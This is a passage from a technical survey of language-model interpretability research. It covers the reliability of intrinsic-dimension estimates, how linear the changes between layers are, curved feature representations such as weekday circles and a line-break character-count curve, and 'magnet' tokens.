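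### Whether the estimates measure a dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise a more basic objection. The estimators aim at the pointwise dimension, which describes how the share of points near $x$ shrinks with distance:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}$$

Here $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the distribution within a distance $r$ of $x$. Most components of a neural network are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor $L$. Everything within $r$ of $x$ therefore ends up within $Lr$ of $x$'s image, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around the image contains at least as large a share. The factor $L$ doesn't affect the limit as $r$ approaches zero, so the dimension at the image can't be higher than at $x$.

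The true dimension should therefore never increase from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

This argument has a gap for language models. The theorem limits the dimension of a layer's full input, which consists of the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt, but a cloud of last tokens contains only part of that input. If every prompt ends with a full stop, for instance, the last tokens all start from the same embedding, apart from any position component. Their hidden states spread out once attention adds context, so the dimension of this cloud can increase without contradicting the theorem.

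Another of their arguments does not have this gap. A model's vocabulary is finite, so prompts up to a given length can produce only finitely many hidden states. At every layer, these states form a finite set of points, which has dimension zero in the strict sense.

An estimate of 10 therefore describes how hidden states are spaced at the distances the estimator uses, not their dimension in this strict sense. Similarly, a tightly wound ball of thread looks three-dimensional from far away and one-dimensional up close, and both descriptions can be useful. But an estimate of 10 isn't evidence that the hidden states lie on a smooth ten-dimensional surface, although Mabrok interprets such numbers that way.

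Schulte and Rügamer also investigated why the dimension estimates rise, using last tokens from 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours increased by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1 and raises the estimate. For example, if the distances from a token to two neighbours grow from 1.0 and 1.1 to 2.0 and 2.1, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and the estimate based on that ratio alone rises from about 10 to about 20.

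The size of the hidden state can't explain this, since all three models use 4,096 numbers at every layer. The average angle between hidden states stayed about the same. The hidden states became longer with depth, but lengthening them all by the same factor would leave the ratios unchanged.

An entropy like the one that reveals compression valleys matched the estimated dimension best, rising and falling with it in all three models. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest reading the dimension profiles as changes in how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. This is a correlation between curves, and the two measures can differ. For example, a spiral has a dimension of one, but its variance extends in several directions.

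In a token cloud from a single prompt, massive activations can make the entropy collapse while barely changing a neighbour-based estimate of dimension. The collapse comes from one hidden state, which contributes only one of the about a thousand ratios used in the neighbour-based estimate.

### Short vectors near the origin

Quemy found a severe distortion in the estimated dimension of token embedding tables. Many tables have a group of vectors unusually close to the origin. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two ordinary vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles, so they lie about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from the vectors in this group. An ordinary token's two nearest neighbours are then both in the group, at almost the same distance. The ratio of those two distances is close to one, which makes the estimated dimension far too high.

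The table shows estimates based on five neighbours.

| Embedding table | All vectors | Shortest 10% removed | All vectors scaled to one length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 122 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| K3 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 90 |

An earlier study concluded that the dimension of Pythia's embedding table grows with model size. Quemy reproduced its figures, but most of the growth disappeared when he removed the short vectors. Removing a random 10% of the vectors raised the estimates slightly. Gemma-4 was unaffected because its embeddings all have the same length. Scaling failed for GLM-4.7 because 485 of its vectors are close to zero and point in the same direction, so they become one tight cluster.

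The estimated dimension also depended on sample size. For Pythia-160M, with the short vectors included, TwoNN gave a dimension of 161 for 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, 28 for 16,000 and 14 for the full vocabulary of about 50,000. Estimates from clouds of different sizes may therefore not be comparable.

These results concern only the embeddings, and Quemy leaves tracking the short vectors through the layers to future work. Researchers could check whether hidden states have the same problem by scaling them all to the same length and repeating the estimate.

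The middle-layer peak holds up best against these critiques. It appears in all three kinds of cloud, with several estimators and in both of Osman and colleagues' regimes, so neither the choice of words nor a particular estimator is likely to have produced it. But all the estimators rely on distances between neighbours, so their agreement doesn't show that dimension itself peaks. The effect of shuffling on single prompts is also fairly secure, since the shuffled prompt contains exactly the same tokens as the original. The absolute values, and comparisons between groups with different vocabularies, are much less reliable.

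### What a dimension leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the dimension wouldn't show what information the hidden states contain. If we swapped the hidden states of "scalpel" and a comma in a paragraph about surgery, every distance in the cloud would stay the same, and so would the dimension, even though the comma would now have the vector for "scalpel". The dimension also can't show whether a direction encodes sentiment, topic or position in the text.

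A higher dimension does not necessarily mean more useful information. *Less is More* (2025) further trained RoBERTa, an encoder model, on a set of dialogues. The average dimension of its hidden states fell for held-out dialogues from the same set, where the model had specialised, but hardly changed for Wikipedia or Reddit text. The estimates also varied widely from token to token, which an average over the whole cloud hides.

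*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* used classifiers that relied on particular parts of speech to sort medical abstracts by specialty. They tended to be more accurate at layers where the part of speech they relied on had a lower dimension, especially for determiners, pronouns and prepositions. The layers with the highest dimension were therefore generally not the best for identifying a document's topic.

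Dimension can still help distinguish kinds of text. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect malicious prompts from the dimension of their token clouds at each layer of Llama. It was 90–94% accurate on three datasets, compared with 53–80% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content. But the classifier had trained on examples from the same datasets. In one of them, the harmless texts came from the Pile and the malicious ones from a collection of jailbreaks, so the classifier could have succeeded there by detecting differences in style.

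None of these measurements isolates punctuation. Viswanathan and colleagues pool punctuation with all other tokens, as does Mabrok. Osman and colleagues study words, and *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* leaves punctuation out. A fair test would compare several thousand hidden states of commas from different texts with the same number for one common noun and one preposition. Because each cloud would contain only one token type, all three estimates would be in the local regime. If the comma's cloud had the highest dimension, the comma's hidden state would vary with context in the most directions, though this alone wouldn't show what those directions encode or whether the model uses them.

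## How nearly linear the change between layers is

Intrinsic dimension describes the token cloud at a single layer. To study how the cloud changes between layers, researchers test how well a single matrix can map every token's hidden state at one layer to that token's hidden state at the next. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the matrix fits best for the tokens from which their decoder most easily rebuilds the preceding text. However, parts of the measurement favour a linear result regardless of what the layer computes.

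### Fitting one matrix to a layer

Put the hidden states of many tokens at layer $\ell$ into the rows of a matrix. Subtract the average row from every row, then divide the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Call the result $\hat H^{\ell}$, and do the same for the next layer. The fit and its score are

$$A^* = \arg\min_A \bigl\|\hat H^{\ell} A - \hat H^{\ell+1}\bigr\|_F^2, \qquad \text{linearity} = 1 - \bigl\|\hat H^{\ell} A^* - \hat H^{\ell+1}\bigr\|_F^2$$

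The squared entries of $\hat H^{\ell+1}$ add up to one, so the linearity score is the share of the next layer's variance that the matrix accounts for. A token's nonlinearity score is the error that remains at that token:

$$E_i^{\ell} = \bigl\|h_i^{\ell} A^* - h_i^{\ell+1}\bigr\|$$

Suppose five tokens have the two-dimensional hidden states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The layer doubles the first four and moves the fifth to (0, 1). The new average is (0, 0.2), and subtracting it gives (2, −0.2), (−2, −0.2), (0, 1.8), (0, −2.2) and (0, 0.8). Without the division by the norm, the best matrix doubles each vector. Its predictions are off by 0.2 for each of the first four tokens and by 0.8 for the fifth. The linearity score is 0.95 even though the layer changed one of the five tokens differently from the rest.

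A layer can make a large change and still get a high score. For example, if it rotated the whole cloud of hidden states by 90 degrees, the score would be exactly 1. The matrix is applied to each token separately, so anything attention brings in from other tokens counts as error unless the matrix can predict it from the token's own hidden state.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses "linear" in another sense. Golden found that, for a given input sequence, a linear system can reproduce a model's next-token prediction almost exactly, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each input needs its own system, much as squaring a number multiplies 3 by 3 but 5 by 5, so the result doesn't imply that one matrix works for all tokens.

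### What the residual connection guarantees

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported linearity scores of about 0.99 between adjacent layers in decoder models such as GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM.

Much of this follows from the residual connection, since a matrix that merely copies the old hidden state misses only the update that the layer adds to it. Write $H^{\ell}$ for the centred hidden states before normalisation and $U$ for the centred updates. The best matrix can't do worse than copying, so

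$$\text{linearity} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|H^{\ell+1}\|_F^2}$$

If the updates are a tenth as large as the new hidden states, the score is at least 0.99, even if the updates are random noise.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each block's output was small compared with the residual stream. When they subtracted the previous layer's hidden states and fitted a matrix to the resulting updates, the linearity score dropped significantly. They acknowledge that the small updates partly explain the high scores. They also found that a few tokens in some layers of OPT-1.3B had much larger errors than the rest, and suggest that these rare cases strongly influence the model's behavior.

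Massive activations can also raise the score. If the first token accounts for 99.9% of the squared length in two adjacent layers, a matrix that maps this token correctly scores about 0.999, even if it maps the other tokens poorly.

A small sample makes a high score even easier to get. In *MLLM-Microscope*, Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026) found almost perfect linearity in two models that process both images and text. But they fitted only 1,563 text tokens, and each hidden state had 4,096 dimensions. With fewer tokens than dimensions, a matrix can generally match any set of outputs exactly, so the text result is weak evidence about the models. The problem is less severe for the image result, which used 21,964 tokens. They also scored the updates alone, but didn't rescale them to length one, so small updates score close to 1 even if the matrix predicts nothing.

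### Fitting the updates alone

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) avoids several of these problems by fitting a linear map from each feed-forward block's input to its output, excluding the residual connection, and testing it on held-out tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the share of variance explained ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, and neighbouring blocks could differ greatly. Pythia-160M has the same size and activation function, but its linearity varies across blocks in a very different pattern, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which blocks are nearly linear. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the linear map explained only 4–7% of the variance.

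Even on new tokens, a high share of explained variance can hide a poor fit on many coordinates. In block 2 of GPT-2 (Whipp counts from zero), the linear map explained 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% for the median coordinate, because nearly all of the variance lay along one direction that the map predicted well. Whipp also replaced the models' original blocks with the linear maps and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

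| Feed-forward block | Variance explained, total | Variance explained, median coordinate | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

The last two blocks were close to linear by both measures, yet replacing them did far more damage than replacing either GPT-2 block. Later layers evidently relied on the small part of the output that the map missed. A linearity score weights errors by size, but the model's predictions may depend on small differences.

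### Replacing whole layers

Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) also removed the most linear layers from OPT models. Removing a few did little harm, and perplexity rose less when they instead replaced the layers with fitted linear maps and trained these to imitate the original layers.

Removing a layer is a linear replacement, because the residual connection then copies the hidden states unchanged. If removal does no harm, the layer's update was unimportant, whether or not it was linear. A better test of linearity is how much a fitted linear map improves on removal. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) reports results for both removal and fitted maps in Mistral-7B, which has 32 blocks. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, where the intact model scored 70.2%.

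| Blocks changed | Removed | Replaced with linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.5% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| 12 | 37.3% | 49.4% |

The linear maps recovered between 13% and 37% of the accuracy lost through removal. They therefore failed to reproduce most of what these blocks contributed, although replacement and removal rank the blocks by different criteria and may not have changed the same ones. Attention layers were easier to replace. The model still scored 70.0% with linear maps in place of eight of them, but it also scored 69.4% with eight removed.

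Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, replaced a run of consecutive blocks with one linear map. Llama 2 7B kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score after this made it a quarter smaller. Its MMLU score fell only from 46.8% to 46.4%, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 71.3% to 59.4%. At higher compression, a linear map was no longer enough and the model needed retraining.

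The small updates may partly result from the standard residual connection. *DepthBench* (2026) measured how strongly layers after the first quarter of a network affect one another, and how much swapping two of them matters. In a standard 32-layer model, about 8% of the swaps scored above 0.15 on its scale, compared with about 46% in a model with a different connection design, Full AttnRes. So many late layers in the standard model make small changes that are partly interchangeable.

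### How training affects linearity

Razzhigaev and colleagues found in 2024 that linearity fell during pretraining and rose during fine-tuning. But the pretraining result is for whole hidden states, while their fine-tuning table covers only the updates. By the bound above, larger updates can lower the score for whole hidden states without any change in how linear the updates are, so the two trends needn't be opposites.

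They also trained small models with an additional penalty on the angle between a token's hidden states in adjacent layers:

$$L_{\text{cos}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \bigl(1 - \cos(h^{\ell}, h^{\ell-1})\bigr)$$

This pulls adjacent layers closer together, but the updates between them became less linear. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 in a 650-million-parameter model and from 41.1 to 42.8 in a 150-million-parameter one. The researchers suggest that the model compensates for having less room to change between layers by processing information less linearly, but they did not test this.

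### The correlation with recoverable context

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev and colleagues averaged each token's nonlinearity score over the layers and compared it with the token's prefix-reconstruction loss. The two were positively correlated in all 13 models, so tokens with more recoverable context tended to change more linearly. The paper also describes this as a correlation between "contextualization" and linearity, which can make the sign confusing because both terms mean the opposite of what the scores measure.

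Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for.

| Model | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.515 | 27% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.482 | 23% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.410 | 17% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.406 | 16% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.401 | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.367 | 13% |
| OPT-13B | 0.359 | 13% |
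| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.328 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.239 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.199 | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.152 | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.050 | under 1% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues call the correlation strong, which overstates it for most of these models. They report that all 13 correlations are statistically significant, but with about 1,500 independent tokens, even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant. The two versions of Llama-3-8B share an architecture and a tokenizer, yet their correlations are 0.050 and 0.328. Either instruction tuning changed the relation, or the measurement is unstable because each model needs its own trained decoder.

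The direction of the correlation is somewhat surprising. The matrix can't predict what attention brings in from other tokens, so one would expect the tokens that gather the most context to have the largest errors. Perhaps commas and articles gather most of their context in a few early layers and then change little, which would keep their average error low. Computing the correlation separately for each layer would test this.

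### Length, frequency and part of speech

The nonlinearity score isn't adjusted for the length of a token's hidden state. If two hidden states have lengths 100 and 10, and the matrix's prediction for each is off by 5% of its length, the errors are 5 and 0.5. Hidden states also tend to get longer in later layers, so those layers can dominate an average over layers.

Another problem with the formula in *LLM-Microscope* is that it applies a matrix fitted to normalised hidden states to the original ones. If a layer doubles every vector, the normalised states before and after it are identical, so the best-fitting matrix leaves each vector unchanged. Applying that matrix to the original states gives each token an error equal to the length of its original vector, even though the layer is perfectly linear. The published software may handle this differently. Correcting the scale and then dividing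 each error by the length of the new hidden state would solve both problems. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) avoids them by using the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual outputs, which depends only on direction.

Word frequency could produce the correlation without any direct link between linearity and context. The fit adds up errors over all tokens, so 50 occurrences of "the" influence the matrix far more than one occurrence of "scalpel". Frequent tokens could therefore have lower nonlinearity. They could also have lower reconstruction loss, because the decoder trained on more of them. If the logarithm of frequency correlated at −0.6 with each measure and nothing else connected the two measures, they would correlate with each other at 0.36, close to the median of the 13 models (0.367).

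Part of speech could have the same effect. If nouns, which have high reconstruction loss, also have larger errors on average, the two measures will correlate across all tokens even if they are unrelated among nouns and among commas. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report controlling for frequency or part of speech.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) provides some evidence against a large effect of frequency or part of speech. Balogh replaced one feed-forward block at a time in GPT-2 Medium with a linear map and measured how much the surprisal changed at each position. Thirteen features, including log frequency, part of speech and position, explained only 0.2–1.3% of the variance in this change. But the change in surprisal at a single position is very noisy, and it doesn't directly measure the error in the hidden state. Balogh also left attention intact, while the nonlinearity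 score covers the whole layer. So frequency and part of speech could still explain much of the correlation in *LLM-Microscope*.

His study also shows why such results need checking on a second set of texts. He identified tokens for which a linear map worked poorly in one set of Wikipedia articles and measured them again in another. How poorly the map worked for a token in the first set was almost uncorrelated with how poorly it worked in the second (0.04). This casts doubt on the apparent split between function words and content words in a classifier he trained to decide when a linear map was good enough.

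The most direct control would compare occurrences of the same token. For each token $i$ of type $w$, such as "the", researchers would subtract the average for that type from both measures:

$$C_i' = C_i - \bar C_{w}, \qquad E_i' = E_i - \bar E_{w}$$

Frequency is the same for every occurrence of a type, so it can't produce a correlation between $C_i'$ and $E_i'$. Part of speech is also constant for types such as "the" and the comma, though not for words such as "run". Researchers would also need to compare tokens at similar positions, correct the errors for length and fit the matrix on separate texts. If the correlation disappeared, the original result would reflect differences between kinds of words. If it remained, occurrences of "the" that hold more recoverable context would also tend to change more linearly.

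## Curves and directions that hold particular quantities

To find where a model stores a piece of information, researchers can vary one quantity, such as the day of the week, and track how the hidden states change. The hidden states sometimes move along a straight line and sometimes trace a circle or a winding curve. One such curve represents how many characters a line of text contains, and a line-break token stores part of that information for later tokens.

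### Directions and circles

A linear feature is a fixed direction in the space of hidden states, and a hidden state that extends further along it has more of the feature. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues removed from film reviews is an example. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, use a more general definition, in which a hidden state is a sum of features:

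$$h = \sum_f \rho_f\, v_f(z_f)$$

Here $\rho_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, $z_f$ is its value and $v_f$ is a vector of length 1. The vector $v_f$ is constant for a linear feature, but for a feature such as the day of the week it changes with $z_f$ while staying within a small subspace. The set of all positions of $v_f$ is the feature's representation manifold.

If a model stored the days of the week along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, these neighbouring days would be the furthest apart. Moving ahead one day would mean adding 1, except on Sunday, when it would mean subtracting 6. A later layer that computes a linear score could rank Monday or Sunday highest but never Wednesday, because such a score rises or falls steadily along a line.

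A circle solves all three problems. Number the days from 0 to 6 and place day $d$ at

$$v(d) = \bigl(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)\bigr)$$

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a unit circle, Sunday is next to Monday, and one rotation matrix moves every day ahead by the same number of days. The dot product with Wednesday's vector is 1 for Wednesday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other days.

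Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, concluded that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but does not add by rotating it. To find the month six months after August, this model adds 8 and 6 in layer 18 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the hidden state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model most often output 14, or sometimes 114. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18.

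Positions between the days on the circle may also have no meaning. Engels and colleagues found that the circles represent time continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean late on Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved a weekday's hidden state by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Moving the hidden state along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In web text, the hidden states formed seven clusters with little in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that researchers draw the smooth ring through them.

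### Predicting a line break

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced a quantity with many more values in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many emails, court rulings and source files have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them learns to predict where each line ends. In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

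To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model has to count the characters since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It also has to learn how long each token is, because a token's integer ID doesn't encode its length. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the line breaks well by the third line at every width.

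They found that each line-break token represents the length of the line it ends, and that the model represents line width only at these tokens. This is a clear case of a boundary token summarizing the text before it, although the summary is a single number and not the line's meaning.

### The counting curve

To see how the model represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues took the hidden states after an early layer and averaged them separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six perpendicular directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages formed a winding curve, part of which resembled a helix.

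A linear probe could nevertheless explain 98.5% of the variance in the count ($R^2$ = 0.985). This is possible even when the representations lie on a curve, just as we can tell from someone's height how far they have climbed a spiral staircase. Classifiers that chose among the 150 counts were typically off by about five characters, so the model holds only an estimate of the count.

The researchers also split the hidden states into sparse features and found ten that cover the curve in overlapping ranges. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. The features and the curve describe the same information, but the curve makes it easier to see how the attention heads use it.

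### Comparing the count with the line width

A simplified version with circles shows how a head can make the comparison. Place a count of $i$ characters at angle $\omega i$ and a line width of $k$ at angle $\omega k$. The head's query and key matrices can rotate one circle relative to the other by a fixed amount, so that the attention score is proportional to

$$\cos\bigl(\omega(i + \varepsilon - k)\bigr)$$

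The score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, so that $k - i = \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a count of 42 on a 50-character line gets the same score as a count of 72 on an 80-character line. If the model stored each number along a single direction, the head would in effect multiply them. A count of 30 on an 80-character line, with 50 characters left, would then score 2,400, while a count of 42 on a 50-character line, with only 8 left, would score 2,100.

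Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku and called them boundary heads. Before the head applies its matrices, the cosine similarity between the vectors for count and width peaked at only about 0.25, when the two numbers were equal. Afterward, it was close to 1 when the width was slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches.

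One boundary head isn't enough to distinguish every number of remaining characters, because its output is nearly the same for 5 and 17. Other heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, and the sum of the heads' outputs gives each number its own position. Late in the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

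### Building the count from several heads

The character count also comes from several heads. One head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for about four tokens and then shifts its attention to the most recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, it adds a signal for roughly 5 to 20 characters. Once it has stopped attending to the line break, about eight tokens must have passed, so it adds a signal for roughly 40 characters. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

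Other heads make the shift at different distances. In the first layer, each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Heads in the second layer refine this rough curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the line break as an attention sink for these heads. Besides absorbing unused attention, it helps the head measure distance, because the weight it receives depends on how many tokens have passed since the break. This holds even if its value vector is always the same. A full stop could serve a similar purpose without holding a summary of its sentence.

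### Testing the mechanism

Three kinds of intervention support this account. Gurnee and colleagues first removed the directions that hold the count from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt from 42 to another number $c$:

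$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state at count $c$. They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers, setting the second-to-last token to a matching lower count. The probability of a line break changed with $c$, and altering only the six dimensions of the curve was sufficient. Similar swaps of the number of remaining characters also controlled the line break.

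Finally, they inserted pairs of characters into the prompt without changing the line length. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but also attend to "@@", which marks positions in a format for listing changes to code. Inserting "@@" disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 pairs they tried had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

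These tests show that the model uses the count and the remaining space. The swaps did not alter the width at the line break, so the evidence for that step comes from the heads' weights, their attention and the "@@" test. Outsiders can't repeat these tests or the rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Why the curve bends

A model could give each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, but that would use 150 dimensions. It could instead put them all on one line, but neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to distinguish from noise. The vectors for high counts would then be very long, and layer normalisation would remove most of the differences in length.

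A bent curve is a compromise. Suppose the counts go once around a circle, with neighbours 2.4° apart, and ten times around a second circle in two more dimensions. If both circles have equal weight, the cosine similarities are as follows.

| Characters apart | One circle | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.956 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The second circle makes counts that differ by five much easier to distinguish, but counts that differ by 15 become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect in the model. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve. Using more dimensions allows finer distinctions but leaves less room in the residual stream for other information.

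Modell and colleagues give a theory of what distances along such a curve mean. They assume that each value of a feature has its own unit vector and that this vector changes continuously with the value. The representation then has the same basic form as the feature: a curve for a range of years, a loop for the dates of a year, and seven points if a feature has only seven values. They also assume that, for nearby values at distance $d$, cosine similarity is a decreasing function $g(d^2)$. Since $g(0) = 1$, two nearby unit vectors $u$ and $v$ satisfy

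$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Distance along the curve is therefore proportional to the change in value, but the length of a shortcut through the surrounding space is not.

In GPT-2 Small, the representations of twentieth-century years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, distances along the curve matched distances on this scale with a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, and used 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, so the fit needs to be confirmed in other models.

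### Shapes from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why months form a circle in the first place. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their separate probabilities. For months, they found that

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} \approx C(\text{interval between } i \text{ and } j)$$

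March and April thus have about the same association as September and October. The researchers call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount changes nothing. Simple word-embedding models learn the main eigenvectors of the table of these associations. If the table depends only on intervals around a cycle, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. When the association falls off exponentially with the interval, the wave that repeats $n$ times a year has a size of approximately

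$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. For $\sigma = 1$, the first three sizes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The largest wave produces the circle, and the faster ones add ripples.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all associations between months from their Wikipedia statistics. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order in word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, so the months' associations with them preserve the pattern.

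The proofs apply to word embeddings, though the predicted shapes also match those in large language models. A word embedding performs no computation on months, so its circle can't exist to help with calendar arithmetic. This fits the finding that Llama-3.1-8B has the circle but adds without using it. The counting curve needs a further explanation. The number of characters on a line depends on all the line's tokens, not on which words appear next to each other, so the model has to compute it.

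### What a curve shows and what it costs

The counting curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, as would a curve for years or temperatures. Gurnee and colleagues studied the curve itself, which also let them identify the quantity the model stores, the tokens where it is stored, the heads that compare it with the line width, and how changing it affects the prediction.

They also had to work out which quantities to look for. They began with probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they trained probes for a mixture of token position and line width that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also hadn't expected to find the width only at line breaks. They found the right quantities through sparse features, which don't require choosing a quantity in advance. Even then, they say the geometric analysis takes a lot of researcher time. Modell and colleagues call their own approach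 "clearly not scalable" because a researcher has to propose a scale for each feature and test it. The meaning of a sentence stored at a full stop has no obvious scale, unlike a character count or a year.

### Tokens that act like magnets

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, look for a pattern that doesn't require choosing a quantity. For each token $i$ at a given layer, they test whether the directions of the other hidden states relative to $h_i$ predict their lengths:

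$$\|h_j\| \approx a + b \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

The $R^2$ of this fit is the token's strength as a magnet. If $b$ is positive, hidden states that point the same way as $h_i$ tend to be longer, and the token is an attracting magnet. If $b$ is negative, they tend to be shorter, and the token is a repelling magnet.

They measured this in 100 English paragraphs with BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama-3.2-3B. To get around the causal mask, they gave the four decoder models each paragraph twice and measured only the second copy. Magnets with a strength of 0.7 to 0.8 were common. In early layers, function tokens were much more likely than content tokens to repel, with correlations of up to 0.8 between magnet strength and token type. This difference faded with depth. Many magnets changed sign in the middle layers, and most models, though not Qwen, settled on one sign by the end.

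Punctuation is among the magnets in at least one example. In "The movie was amazing.", "The", "was" and the full stop repel strongly in early layers, while "The" and "amazing" attract in later ones. The study's labels distinguish only content words from everything else, and it reports no separate result for punctuation, so commas and full stops may behave differently from articles.

The definition of a "magnet" token requires only a correlation, although the name suggests that the token acts on others. If the function tokens in a layer had short vectors that pointed in similar directions, and the content tokens had longer vectors that pointed elsewhere, every function token would count as a repelling magnet even if no token had affected another.

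Liu, Srinivasan and Penn tested whether magnets matter by zeroing them in versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned to label parts of speech or judge sentiment. They compared the results with those from zeroing the same number of random tokens.

| Layer, magnets zeroed | Sentiment: random | Sentiment: magnets | Parts of speech: random | Parts of speech: magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, repelling | 77.9% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 6.8% |
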